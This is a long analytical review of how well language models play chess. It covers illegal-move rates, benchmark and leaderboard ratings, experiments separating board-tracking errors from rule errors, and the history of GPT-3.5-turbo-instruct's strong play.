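The chat models of 2022 to 2024 played between 48% and 87% of their moves legally. The main companies' models from September to November 2026 reach 98% to 100% at high reasoning effort. Most of that gain depends on the models working through the position in writing. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, all from 2026, still play only about 93% of their moves legally, so nearly every game contains an illegal move. But GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the completion model that Carlini used, reached 99.6% without reasoning in 2023, and it still has the highest rating of any model that does not reason.

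Lichess does not let a player's rating fall below 400, but this leaderboard has no minimum, and several of its ratings are negative. It assigns a fixed rating of 400 to a program that picks legal moves at random, so GPT-4, at 6, ranks well below random play. The random program has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games, presumably because it never makes an illegal move and most of its opponents eventually make two. A low rating here can therefore mean that a model plays bad chess or that it seldom reaches the end of a game.

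Progress has also been uneven, so a company's newest model is not necessarily its best at chess. At high effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 1430, GPT-5.2 scored 1072 and GPT-5.4 scored 1148. GPT-5.5 then fell to 378, below random play, before GPT-5.6 Sol reached 1587 and GPT-6 Astra reached 1996. GPT-5.5 scored no higher than 523 at any other effort setting, so the drop doesn't look like the result of one unlucky run.

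Many entries are based on few games. Gemini 4 Argon at high effort has made no illegal moves, but it has played only six games. If it made about 240 moves in those games, a model with a true error rate as high as 1.2% would still have a one in twenty chance of making no illegal moves, and it would make at least one in 39% of its games. The 95% confidence intervals on the ratings are also wide, from 2038 to 2449 for Gemini 4 Carbon and from 1973 to 2384 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the order of the top models could easily change.

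Single games are even weaker evidence. *Personal evaluation of llms through chess* covers one game against each major model, played in 2025, and reports that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 completed theirs without hallucinating. On the leaderboard, about 84% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's moves are legal without reasoning and 86% with it, so it would rarely get through a game of normal length without an illegal move. The human player's prompts may have suited it better, or it may have been lucky.

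### Failing to beat random moves

In Kolasani and colleagues' test, models can request a list of legal moves on every turn, which makes it easy to play legally. In the first stage, each model plays 30 games as Black against a program that moves at random, with a limit of 100 moves per side.

Even so, the 29 models without reasoning training lost an average of 72% of their games against the random player because they failed to produce a valid action or move, and they won fewer than 1%. For the 15 reasoning models, the figures were 24% and 45%. The random player almost never won by checkmate.

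GPT-4o lost none of its 30 games through an invalid reply, but it drew 90% of them, and its games lasted an average of 195 half-moves out of a possible 200. It could consistently choose legal moves from a list, yet rarely managed to checkmate an opponent that was not trying to prevent it. At medium effort, o3 won all 30 of its games, in about 40 half-moves each.

Move quality followed the same pattern. GPT-4.1-mini, which does not reason, blundered on 31% of its turns, compared with 4% for o4-mini at medium effort, a reasoning model from about the same period. On their public leaderboard, Kolasani and colleagues say the improvement came with the reasoning models of 2025, since most models in 2024 could barely compete with a player making random moves.

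In the second stage, the best models played Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength. The highest-rated, o3 at low effort, scored 758 on a scale tied to Chess.com, which is a little above the site's average and far below a serious club player's rating.

Kolasani and colleagues also varied the prompt and ran 30 games against the random player for each version, counting a draw as half a win. In the normal set-up, o4-mini at low effort scored 73%. Showing the board as a FEN instead of a diagram raised its score to 95%. It scored 97% when the prompt supplied the board and the legal moves directly and the only possible action was to move, so part of its apparent weakness at chess came from trouble with the procedure for requesting information.

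Without the list of legal moves, the score of xAI's Grok 3 Mini fell from 62% to 37%, while o4-mini's rose from 73% to 87%. Kolasani and colleagues suggest that some models may do better when they rely on their own reasoning. The changes could also be due to chance, because a score near 75% from 30 games has a standard error of up to 8 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a larger one. The rise from 73% to 97% is harder to attribute to chance.

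### Strength against other models and engines

In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data science platform owned by Google, opened Game Arena, where models play each other. Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* quotes the announcement as saying that current models did "not very well atm". Eight models played in a knockout tournament: o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash from Google, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4, and the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.

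OpenAI's o3 won. The Spectator called the play "woeful" but noted that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. That would have been an achievement for a chat model two years earlier.

A knockout of eight players is a poor measure of their relative strength, so the organisers also had every model play every other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced more than a hundred games per pair. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports at least 40, played from text alone without tools or move validation. The estimated human-equivalent ratings from these games were 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4.

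By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, described a significant improvement on the Gemini 2.5 generation. Kelly is a product manager at Google DeepMind, which makes these models, but the public leaderboard in the table above shows the same improvement. On that leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 345 and 93% of its moves are legal, compared with 1963 and 99.7% for Gemini 3 Pro at high effort.

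Games between language models can rank them without showing how well any of them plays. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) tested general models against engines, mainly to compare them with QUEEN, their own specialised chess model. The eight opponents had ratings from 1978 to 2865 on the Lichess scale. Each model played four games against each opponent, starting from one of two common openings. At high effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a rating of 2201, GPT-5.6 Sol 2071 and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna 1822.

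By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 2201 would be expected to score about 10 points from those 32 games, with most of those points coming against the three weakest engines. The rating is uncertain by about 175 points either way. Most people who play chess never reach this level, but even the upper end of the range is below the median FIDE Master on Lichess. Bhaskar and colleagues put that median at 2470 and the median grandmaster at 2730.

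Bhaskar and colleagues also scored single moves, which avoids the problem of rating scales. On 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a move that lowered its winning chances by less than 10 percentage points in 89% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 87%. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, where usually only one move works, both scored about 82%. In the positions from human games, the models made a serious error every eight or nine moves on average. They can still beat casual players at that rate, but a master would exploit most of the errors.

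The newest models have faced fewer opponents so far. On the public leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has won seven games, lost five and drawn one. GPT-6 Astra at high effort has won 22, lost 28 and drawn 11. The site's rough conversion to the international chess federation's scale puts Gemini 4 Carbon at about 2130, the level of a strong club player, and GPT-6 Astra at about 1760, the level of an average club player. The leaderboard's maker expects language models to do worse against people, who are better than engines at finding a weakness and exploiting it repeatedly.

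### Finding the one good move

In a whole game, a model may remember the opening but also faces positions it has never seen. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models only on unseen positions, using 100 that appear in no other source. To create them, Epoch AI generated games in which the first six moves were random and Stockfish played the rest at varying strengths. It then used full-strength Stockfish to find positions where the player had missed the single best move, and discarded those where that move was an obvious capture.

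The model receives a chess position in FEN notation, without a list of legal moves, and has enough room for very long reasoning. It submits one move, which must exactly match the expected answer to score. Illegal moves and legal but inferior moves both score zero, so the benchmark measures chess ability but doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, no leading model reached 40%. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64%, the highest of 55 models, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). With 100 puzzles, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

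Epoch AI also gave five people 20 of the puzzles each. The two best, rated 2400 and 2035 by the US Chess Federation, each answered 75% correctly, while a player rated 2265 got only half right. The remaining two, rated 1700 by the federation and 2000 on Chess.com, scored 47% and 40%. Players who reported a time took between two and seven minutes per puzzle.

GPT-5.6 Sol therefore scores between the best of these players and the rest. The sampled puzzles were harder than average. AI models score 5.4 points lower on them than on the full set, so a fair comparison is roughly 59% against 75%. With only 20 puzzles per person, the human scores could easily be 10 points too high or too low. Still, these people play in tournaments, and the models of 2024 could not reliably beat a program that moves at random.

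An outside audit in October 2026 found a flaw in the benchmark that put some models at a disadvantage. Several versions of Claude often used up their token allowance before submitting a move, and the benchmark scored this as a failure. In version 2, which Epoch AI released on 14 October, the test program prompts a model to continue if its answer breaks off, and to move immediately if the allowance runs out. Epoch AI re-ran every model it could and describes the new scores as broadly similar to the old ones.

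### One model rated 1149 and 2201

ChessBench rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149 in July 2026, and Bhaskar and colleagues rated it at 2201 in October. Readers who see only one of these ratings will conclude that the best language models are either novices or strong amateurs, depending on which one they see.

Luck can't explain the difference. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had been a 1149 player on the scale that Bhaskar and colleagues used, its expected score over its 32 games would have been less than a tenth of a point. A rating of 2201 implies about ten points.

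Some of the difference may come from the rating scale. *ChessBench* warns that its ratings may not be interchangeable with official ones. But a simple shift in scale would not change the gaps between models, and those gaps differ widely between the two sets of ratings. *ChessBench* puts GPT-5.5 only 30 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the gap is more than 1,600 points on the public leaderboard, which also uses a Lichess scale. The test conditions must be helping some models and hurting others.

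A difference in reasoning effort could plausibly explain a large gap in ratings. On the public leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1963 at high effort and 623 at medium. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, is rated 2178 at high effort and 2037 at medium, so a medium setting in ChessBench would explain only a small part of the gap. A lower setting might explain much more, since Gemini 3 Flash falls from 1866 at medium effort to 649 at low. The York text does not give the effort setting used for ChessBench's ratings.

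The input also affects performance. Bhaskar and colleagues gave the models the current FEN and the earlier ones, and asked them to analyze the candidate moves in detail before answering. In experiments by Kolasani and colleagues, switching from a diagram to a FEN was enough to raise one model's score by more than 20 percentage points. Bhaskar and colleagues did not supply a list of legal moves, so such a list cannot explain the higher rating.

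The York text treats forfeits as the cause of the low ratings. Their effect on a rating depends on the opponents. If a model forfeits 19% of its games, the most that ChessBench's coherence score allows for Gemini 3.1 Pro, its expected score against an equal opponent falls from 50% to about 40%, which is worth some 70 rating points. Against much weaker opponents, the forfeits lower its rating far more, because it can never score above 81% however well it plays. The Elo formula converts 81% into a rating only 252 points above the opponents' average, so if they averaged 900, the model could not get past about 1150.

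This would explain the puzzle only if ChessBench's opponents were that weak, and the York text does not describe them. Bhaskar and colleagues used no opponent rated below 1978, so an occasional forfeit would have lowered their models' ratings only slightly. They do not say how they handled illegal moves in these games. If they allowed retries, the ratings would be higher still.

Two more measurements help to decide which rating to trust. The public leaderboard's 2178 is only 23 points below the 2201, although its makers used different opponents, different prompts and an openly stated forfeit rule. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a rating of 1869 for the same model on another site, AI Chess Leaderboard. Three of the four results are well above ChessBench's 1149. The most reasonable reading is that Gemini 3.1 Pro plays at roughly 2000 to 2200 on the Lichess scale when it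 can see the board and reason at length, and that ChessBench tested it under less favourable conditions.

o3's rating also varied by source. It was 758 in the Dragon games, 1334 on the public leaderboard and 1686 in Game Arena. The 758 rating is on the Chess.com scale and comes from games o3 played at low effort, including some it lost because of time-outs.

### What the trend leaves open

In 2023, the best general models made several illegal moves per game. The best now make one every few games, or fewer, without a list of legal moves or a chess engine. This improvement is evidence against the view that any language model will keep making illegal moves at the old rate, and against the York text's claim that the problem does not improve with capability. Marcus's narrower claim, that these models cannot play with complete reliability, is still true of most of them.

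The trend is weaker evidence about state tracking, because the public leaderboard, Bhaskar and colleagues and Epoch AI all show the model the current position. A model that plays 99.7% of its moves legally under those conditions can read a board and apply the rules, but it may not be able to work out the same board from the list of moves. Marcus and yosefk care most about that second ability. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had to work from the moves alone in Carlini's games, so its results are more relevant to their argument than those of many stronger models.

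A fair common test would have each model play both with the board visible and with only the game record. It would withhold the list of legal moves and report the share of moves that are legal at the first attempt, counting unreadable answers and time-outs separately. After an illegal move, the tester could record the error and let the model try again. A rating would then measure playing strength, and a second figure would give the share of games without illegal moves. Every model would face the same opponents, which would have to be close to it in strength. Each result would state the reasoning effort used.

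The test would also need more games than most of these projects have played. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below 0.1%, a tester would have to see about 3,000 consecutive legal moves, or 75 games of 40 moves. Bhaskar and colleagues stopped at 32 games per model because of the cost, which often exceeded $15 per game for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that price, 75 games would cost more than $1,100. The same number of games would cost less than $30 with Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, which costs about 35 cents a game on the public leaderboard.

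## What goes wrong when a model makes an illegal move

A model may make an illegal move because it lost track of the game, misread a board in its prompt or misapplied a rule. A count of illegal moves does not separate these causes, and a careless count may include answers that the test program could not read. Much of the data that separates the causes comes from *ChessArena*, in which 13 language models played more than 800 games with several kinds of prompt.

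### Answers that the test program cannot read

In these games, the model must give its move in a fixed format, and the program records a parsing error if it cannot extract a move. It counts illegal moves separately and allows up to five retries. The table gives each result as a share of all attempts. The last column, calculated from the others, excludes parsing errors. Every prompt used for the table gave the current position in FEN.

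| Model | Legal-move list | Unreadable | Illegal | Legal | Legal share of readable moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | no | 51.1% | 1.6% | 47.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 31.8% | 0.5% | 67.7% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 38.5% | 9.2% | 52.3% | 85.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | yes | 2.1% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | no | 16.9% | 8.7% | 74.4% | 89.5% |
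| GPT-4.1 | yes | 5.0% | 1.6% | 93.4% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 9.8% | 18.4% | 71.8% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | yes | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 1.4% | 40.8% | 57.8% | 58.6% |

Without the list, o3 failed on more than half of its attempts, almost always because the program couldn't read its answer. Counting every failed attempt as an illegal move would rank o3 below DeepSeek-V3. But among the moves the program could read, about 3% of o3's were illegal, compared with 40% of DeepSeek-V3's.

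The researchers attribute the unreadable answers to weak instruction-following. This explanation is doubtful for o3, because only 7.4% of its answers were unreadable in games where it received the moves without the board. The reasoning models were limited to 16,384 tokens per reply, so some replies may have been cut off before the answer. Whatever the cause, the unreadable answers don't show how well o3 knew the board.

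### Why replaying a game is hard

To find the current position, a player who has only a list of moves must start from the initial position and apply the moves one by one. An ordinary program does this with a loop that runs once per move. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, instead passes every token through the same fixed number of layers, often several dozen, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. The 80th half-move of a game goes through the same number of layers as the first, although its effect depends on all the moves before it.

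UCI notation makes the board harder to track because a move such as c6d4 does not name the piece. To identify the piece now on d4, a network has to identify the piece that was on c6, which may have arrived from b8 several moves earlier.

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, cite a formal treatment of this problem, *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, by Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024). It covers transformers and state-space models, an alternative design that keeps a running summary of the text. With a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, both can solve only problems that suit a shallow parallel computation. Neither can follow an arbitrarily long shuffle of five objects, and a chess game in source-and-destination notation can encode such a shuffle. So no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track every possible game, however long, in a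 single pass. The proof assumes that two classes of computational problem, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different.

This limit matters less for a game of normal length. Two consecutive moves amount to one larger rearrangement of the board, and a network can work out many such pairs at the same time. It can then combine pairs into fours and fours into eights. Leaving aside complications such as castling, seven rounds of combining cover 128 half-moves, more than most games contain. A network with dozens of layers therefore has enough of them to track an ordinary game, though it may not have learned to.

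Written working also relaxes the limit. If the model writes down the position after each move, it only has to make one update at a time, and a longer game takes more text. This uses many tokens, since a FEN takes perhaps 40 and a game of 80 half-moves would need more than 3,000. It also helps only if every update is right, because an error in one position carries over to the next. In one *ChessArena* example, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking began to retrace a knight's path and then repeated the moves f7h8 and h8f7 over and over.

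### Networks trained to report the board

Walker and Lyons measured how well networks can track a game without writing out intermediate steps. They trained a transformer and three recurrent networks (which update a running memory after each move) on 10 million games from Lichess. After every move, the network had to output the contents of all 64 squares, whose turn it was, the castling and en passant rights, and the move counters. A single error made the whole answer count as wrong.

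The largest networks had about 35 to 43 million parameters, tiny for a language model. On human games outside their training data, all four designs got at least 99.95% of positions entirely right. The transformer needed more capacity to reach this accuracy, and at 3 and 8 million parameters it was well behind the recurrent networks.

Walker and Lyons then tested the networks on games of random legal moves. When they cut these games to the lengths of human games, the largest networks still got between 96.6% and 99.0% of positions right. Uncut random games tend to be much longer than human games, and on these the best network got only about 80% right. One recurrent network fell to 61%, although it had come second on the shorter random games.

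Given these results, the formal limit is unlikely to explain why a chatbot loses track of a knight by move 10. A small transformer can track a normal game almost perfectly if it is trained to. The drop on random moves gives some support to yosefk's observation that strange moves cause a model to make errors, but the drop is small at normal game lengths. A chatbot's task is harder in one respect, because its training seldom includes the correct contents of every square. A particular chatbot may therefore have learned much less than the experiment shows this kind of network can learn.

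### A legal move after 40 moves without a board

The most direct test for general language models is to give them a game record and ask for the final position. Aidan Cooper's PGN2FEN benchmark (2025) does this, and Wen and colleagues say it exposes failures to reconstruct the board over long games.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can give one legal move after reading a record of more than 40 moves in algebraic notation, with no board. It uses final positions with few legal moves so that a guess would seldom succeed. In one example, the only legal moves were five king moves. Each model answered 50 such questions.

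| Model | Wrong without reasoning | Wrong with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 36% |

Without reasoning, GPT-4o got 90% wrong and GPT-4o-mini 98%, while o3, which always reasons, got 6% wrong. GPT-5.5 got a perfect score, but with only 50 questions, that is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. Even so, current reasoning models can usually find a legal move from a long game record alone, the ability Marcus and yosefk said was missing.

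The models without reasoning had only 256 tokens for their answers, too few to write out the game position by position. The comparison is therefore unfair as a ranking of models, but it is a good test of whether writing out intermediate steps helps them track the state of the game. The improvement is expected given how a transformer computes.

Liu and colleagues also ran the questions with a FEN in which two pieces had swapped places, to test whether bad information would mislead the models, but several did much better with it. GPT-4o's error rate fell from 90% to 46%, GLM-5's from 94% to 38%, and that of GPT-5.5 without reasoning from 26% to 8%. If a slightly wrong board helps this much, the lack of a board must have caused many of the original errors. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-3-30B barely changed and still failed on more than 95% of questions, so they had some other problem as well. The error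 rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning rose from 10% to 26%, perhaps because it relied on the false FEN when it could have worked out the board itself.

### Misread boards and misapplied rules

Models also make illegal moves when the prompt shows the current board. Wen and colleagues examined GPT-5's wrong answers and found that the model mentioned pieces that were not on the board and placed knights on the wrong squares, even though every question included a FEN. It also made errors about which moves were legal, and sometimes analyzed the position correctly but gave a final move that didn't follow from the analysis. To check how much misreading mattered, the researchers added a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt. Overall scores improved markedly, although the list only repeated information already in the FEN.

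In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice that a position is impossible. They generated 500 positions that break the rules, such as ones with two white kings or a white pawn on the first row, and asked six models to evaluate them. They instructed the models to check each position and return an empty value if it was illegal. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model that reasoned before answering, rejected 96.0% of the positions. GPT-5.1 rejected 90.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.2%, Kimi K2 Turbo 74.0%, Grok 4.1 Fast 55.6% and DeepSeek Chat 44.2%.

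A high rejection rate is good evidence of rule knowledge only if the model also accepts legal positions, and these models often did not. Hu and colleagues took 500 legal positions without pawns and rotated the board by 180 degrees, which leaves the position legal. The six models returned 1,367 empty values for the 3,000 rotated positions, compared with 355 before the rotation, and nearly all of the 1,367 came with a claim that the position was illegal. In 818 cases, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour. Grok returned an empty value for at least one of the two positions in 387 of the 500 legal pairs, but accepted 44% of the impossible ones.

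A model that rejects a position because "White has two kings" is applying the right rule to a misread board. Hu and colleagues suggest that models misread FENs when the pieces are listed in an unusual order, because they are used to strings with Black's pieces near the start and White's near the end. The positions were also odd, since Hu and colleagues made them by playing random moves and then removing all the pawns. Five of the six models answered without reasoning, so the result may not apply to the reasoning models that now play best.

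Spotting an impossible position is also a different skill from working out which moves are legal. *ChessArena* tests the second skill more directly by asking models to name the piece on a given square and list its legal moves. Over 200 questions, DeepSeek-V3 identified the piece 97% of the time, but 18% of the moves it listed were wrong and it left out 25% of the legal ones. GPT-4.1 identified 98% of the pieces, with 11% of its listed moves wrong and 8% of the legal ones missing. o3 identified 98.5% of the pieces, with 1.5% of its listed moves wrong and 1.5% of the legal ones missing. The two older chat models were much more reliable at identifying a piece than at working out its moves. Some of their move errors may still come from misreading the board, because a bishop's legal moves, for example, depend on what stands on its diagonals.

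Illegal moves are more common on crowded boards. Across all the games, 5.5% of attempts were illegal when at least 24 pieces remained, compared with 1.6% when there were 12 or fewer. If losing track of the game were the main cause, illegal moves should become more common towards the end. The comparison is somewhat biased because weak models often forfeit before they reach an endgame. But most of these prompts showed the board, so misreading it and getting the rules wrong are likelier causes.

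### What a list of legal moves can prove

In ChessBench, the share of legal moves rose from 8% to 73% when the model was given a list of legal moves. This result does not show whether the model had lost track of the position or could not work out the legal moves from it. A list can help greatly even when the model has no game to replay. DeepSeek-V3's prompt showed the board both with and without the list, and adding the list cut its illegal moves from 41% of attempts to less than 1%.

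To separate these explanations, a tester needs the same positions in four versions, with the board shown or hidden and the list supplied or withheld. *ChessArena* ran a very similar test on 1,000 positions. In the versions without a board, the model received the whole game as a conversation, one move per message. The figures are the percentage of legal moves.

| Model | Board and list | Board only | Moves and list | Moves only |
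|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.6 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 | 85.5 | 98.7 | 68.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 99.8 | 90.7 | 97.8 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 94.7 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5 | 71.6 | 96.8 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6 | 68.4 | 98.2 | 77.3 |

A list of legal moves can improve different models' scores for different reasons. When Doubao had only the moves played so far, adding the list raised its score by 54 points. Showing it the board instead raised the score by 47, so most of its illegal moves came from losing track of the game. The same is true of DeepSeek-R1 and o3. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the list added 21 points, but showing the board lowered the score by 9. Its illegal moves can't be due mainly to a missing board, because it made more of them with the board in its prompt.

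Game length supports the same conclusion. When the models were given only the moves, DeepSeek-R1's legal moves came after an average of 72 turns of conversation and its illegal ones after 112. For GPT-4.1, both averages were 94. The researchers read the replies and found that the reasoning models were trying to rebuild the board, while GPT-4.1 mostly continued with the piece it had just moved. In one game it had moved its bishop to h3, so its next move was h3e6. Unless the opponent has just captured that piece, it is still where the model left it, so a guess of this kind will often be legal. GPT-4.1 may therefore have needed very little knowledge of the board to reach 72.7%.

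Giving a model a list of legal moves can also affect how it chooses a move. On about 1,000 puzzles that showed the board, GPT-4.1 solved 15.9% without the list and 7.2% with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 19.9% to 14.0%.

A better experiment would have the model write out the whole board before it moves. The experimenter would then check the move against both the real position and the written one. If the move is illegal in the real position but legal on the written board, the model has lost track of the game, or has misread the board if the prompt showed it. If the model wrote the board correctly and the move is still illegal, the model has misapplied a rule.

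Researchers asked two reasoning models to write the final positions of 100 games in FEN, a standard notation for chess positions, from the moves alone. DeepSeek-R1 got 5% exactly right and Doubao 1%. These scores probably understate how well the models tracked the games, because a single error made an answer wrong and many answers had the wrong move number, which FEN includes. DeepSeek-R1 also found a legal move in 45% of a larger set of positions, far more often than it wrote a perfect FEN. Scoring each square separately, and then checking the chosen move against the written board, would show which errors mattered. The board a model writes may still differ from whatever it uses to choose a move, and researchers would have to examine its activations to check.

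## Strong chess from models given game records

If training and prompting explain most illegal moves, a language model trained on enough game records should play legal chess when its input looks like a game record. The first attempts supported this only weakly.

### GPT-2 and 2.8 million games

In *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 2.8 million chess games in PGN, most of them from players rated above 2000. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web text. The researchers gave the model the game records but not the rules of chess.

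About 10% of its moves were illegal. If that rate were constant, nearly every 40-move game would contain an illegal move, so the program for playing against the model filtered them out with an ordinary chess library. One sample game in the paper follows the Najdorf variation of the Sicilian Defence, a very common opening, for eight moves. White then plays Rxe6+, although neither white rook can reach e6. By move 18 the record contains axa4+, which is impossible in any position.

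Noever and colleagues describe strong play early in the game and weaker play later. They did not measure the model's strength against an engine. The 2637 rating mentioned in the paper seems to refer to the ratings the model wrote into its own game headers. They also asked whether a simple statistical model of move sequences could produce equally convincing games.

These results fit Marcus's account well, since the model reproduced familiar openings and broke down soon after leaving them. But the method can do better than 10%. Later networks trained only on game records, such as Adam Karvonen's, make far fewer illegal moves.

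### A completion model that played club chess

On 18 September 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, Slatton (2023) reported that the model played chess at about 1800 Elo. It easily beat a level of Stockfish rated about 1700, lost respectably to one rated about 2000, and never produced an illegal move. Slatton's earlier bot, built on GPT-4, had lost badly to an engine that looked only one half-move ahead, even when the prompt described the board and asked for written reasoning.

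Carlini connected the model to Lichess as a bot that anyone could challenge. It played at least a few thousand moves without making an illegal one, which suggests an illegal-move rate of about 0.1% or less.

Carlini also tested the model on several thousand Lichess puzzles. The puzzle database gives each position only as a FEN, without the moves that led to it, so Carlini found the game each puzzle came from and gave the model the record up to that point. The model had to get every move of the solution right to pass. It solved one puzzle rated 2600, in which the winning move puts the queen on a defended square, but failed others that Carlini calls trivial, including one where it only had to push a pawn.

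Mathieu Acher, the computer scientist who later tested o3 for Marcus, ran the largest test from that period. *Debunking the Chessboard* describes 878 games by four OpenAI models, run on a budget of $100. Acher gave the two completion models a PGN header and the moves so far. The two chat models were told to play as a grandmaster, then received the moves in separate messages. Acher limited every reply to five or six tokens, which was enough for a move but not for any reasoning.

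The models in the table played against Stockfish, except in at least 21 of text-davinci-003's 73 games, where the opponent was a program that moved at random. A game counts as spoiled if the model ever produced anything other than a legal move. The ratings count spoiled games as losses.

| Model | Type | Games | Spoiled games | Faulty moves | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | completion | 439 | 16% | 0.30% | 1696 |
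| GPT-4 | chat | 94 | 32% | 0.66% | 1305 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | chat | 30 | 93% | not given | none |
| text-davinci-003 | completion | 73 | 99% | not given | none |

The 16% for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct makes it look much less reliable than it was at moving pieces. In 53 of the 70 spoiled games, the model wrote "1-0" or the start of it, which is how PGN records a win for White. In six more it promoted a pawn without naming the new piece, and in five it began a comment. That leaves six games, or 1.4%, with an actual illegal move. (Acher's discussion of these errors counts eight, of which three moved a pinned piece and three jumped over another piece.)

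Acher considers whether the model was resigning when it produced "1-0". All but one of the 49 complete examples came when the model was playing Black, and Stockfish judged Black to be clearly lost in 44 of the 48 positions Acher checked, so the model was accurate about when the game was effectively over. But both of the headers that Acher prints already give the result as "1-0". A simpler explanation than resignation is that this text makes "1-0" a likely next token once White is clearly winning.

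Acher's best estimate of the model's strength is 1750, plus or minus 50, on a scale based on rough ratings for Stockfish's skill levels. Changing the players' names and ratings in the header, such as by naming the model Magnus Carlsen, made no clear difference.

### The same board with a different history

Memorized openings would not explain GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's results in strange positions. Acher began 73 games with ten random moves before the model and Stockfish took over, and the model made an illegal move in only two of the games. In another 61 games, its opponent moved at random throughout. Incomplete promotions or comments spoiled 16 of these games, and the model won 44 of the other 45 and drew one.

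These results are hard to reconcile with yosefk's expectation that unusual moves will make a language model lose track of the pieces, though they do not prove that the model tracked the board accurately throughout. The random openings soon left one side far ahead, so Acher could not use those games to measure how well the model played.

Carlini found that a strange game history did make the model's moves worse. A program called proofgame can construct a legal but absurd game that leads to a given position. When Carlini replaced the real records of the puzzle games with these constructed ones, the model did only about half as well, although the boards were identical. An ordinary engine would choose its move the same way in both cases, apart from matters such as repetition.

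Carlini gives two possible explanations. The absurd moves may make the record look like a game between weak players, so that weak moves become the likely continuation, or they may disrupt the model's internal board. The first would produce legal but poor moves, and the second should also produce more illegal ones. Carlini's test counted both poor and illegal moves as failures, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Illegal moves remained rare after Acher's random openings, which favours the first explanation, but ten random moves disrupt a game less than making every move absurd.

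The first explanation also fits an experiment with the chat model GPT-3.5-turbo. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* reports that the model suggested markedly better moves when continuing games between players rated at least 1800 than games between players rated below 1400. If a model's strength depends on how strong the players in the record seem, a single rating applies only to the kind of record used to measure it.

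### Chess data, chat training or prompt format

The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is weaker evidence than Acher claims in a post calling it the first solid evidence that training for chat makes a GPT model worse at a well-defined problem. The two models differed in their training, but they also received the game in different formats, and outsiders do not know how much chess was in either model's training data. Text-davinci-003 is also a completion model and failed, so being a completion model is not enough to play well.

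In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight tried to sort out the possible causes in the post *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*. Dynomight ran 13 language models against Stockfish on its lowest difficulty setting. The small open model Llama 3.2 3B lost all 50 of its games, according to Dataconomy, and larger open models did only slightly better. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct as the one surprise.

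Dynomight suggested four explanations:

- Large models learn chess from their original training, and instruction training then destroys the ability.
- GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had read more chess games than the others.
- Some transformer designs are better suited to chess.
- Chess competes with other kinds of text in the training data, and the outcome depends on the mixture.

The open models' results counted against the first explanation, because several had versions without instruction training that played about as badly as the chat versions. However, a comment in *Rauno's Shortform* objects that Dynomight had given these untuned models a prompt written as an instruction, which is not how people normally test them. A plain game record might have produced better play.

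Some documentary evidence supports the second explanation. In *21st November 2024*, Willison (2024) quotes an appendix to OpenAI's December 2023 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. According to the appendix, GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN, and OpenAI kept only games whose players were rated 1800 or higher. If GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on similar data, that would help explain why it played so much better than text-davinci-003 and the open models.

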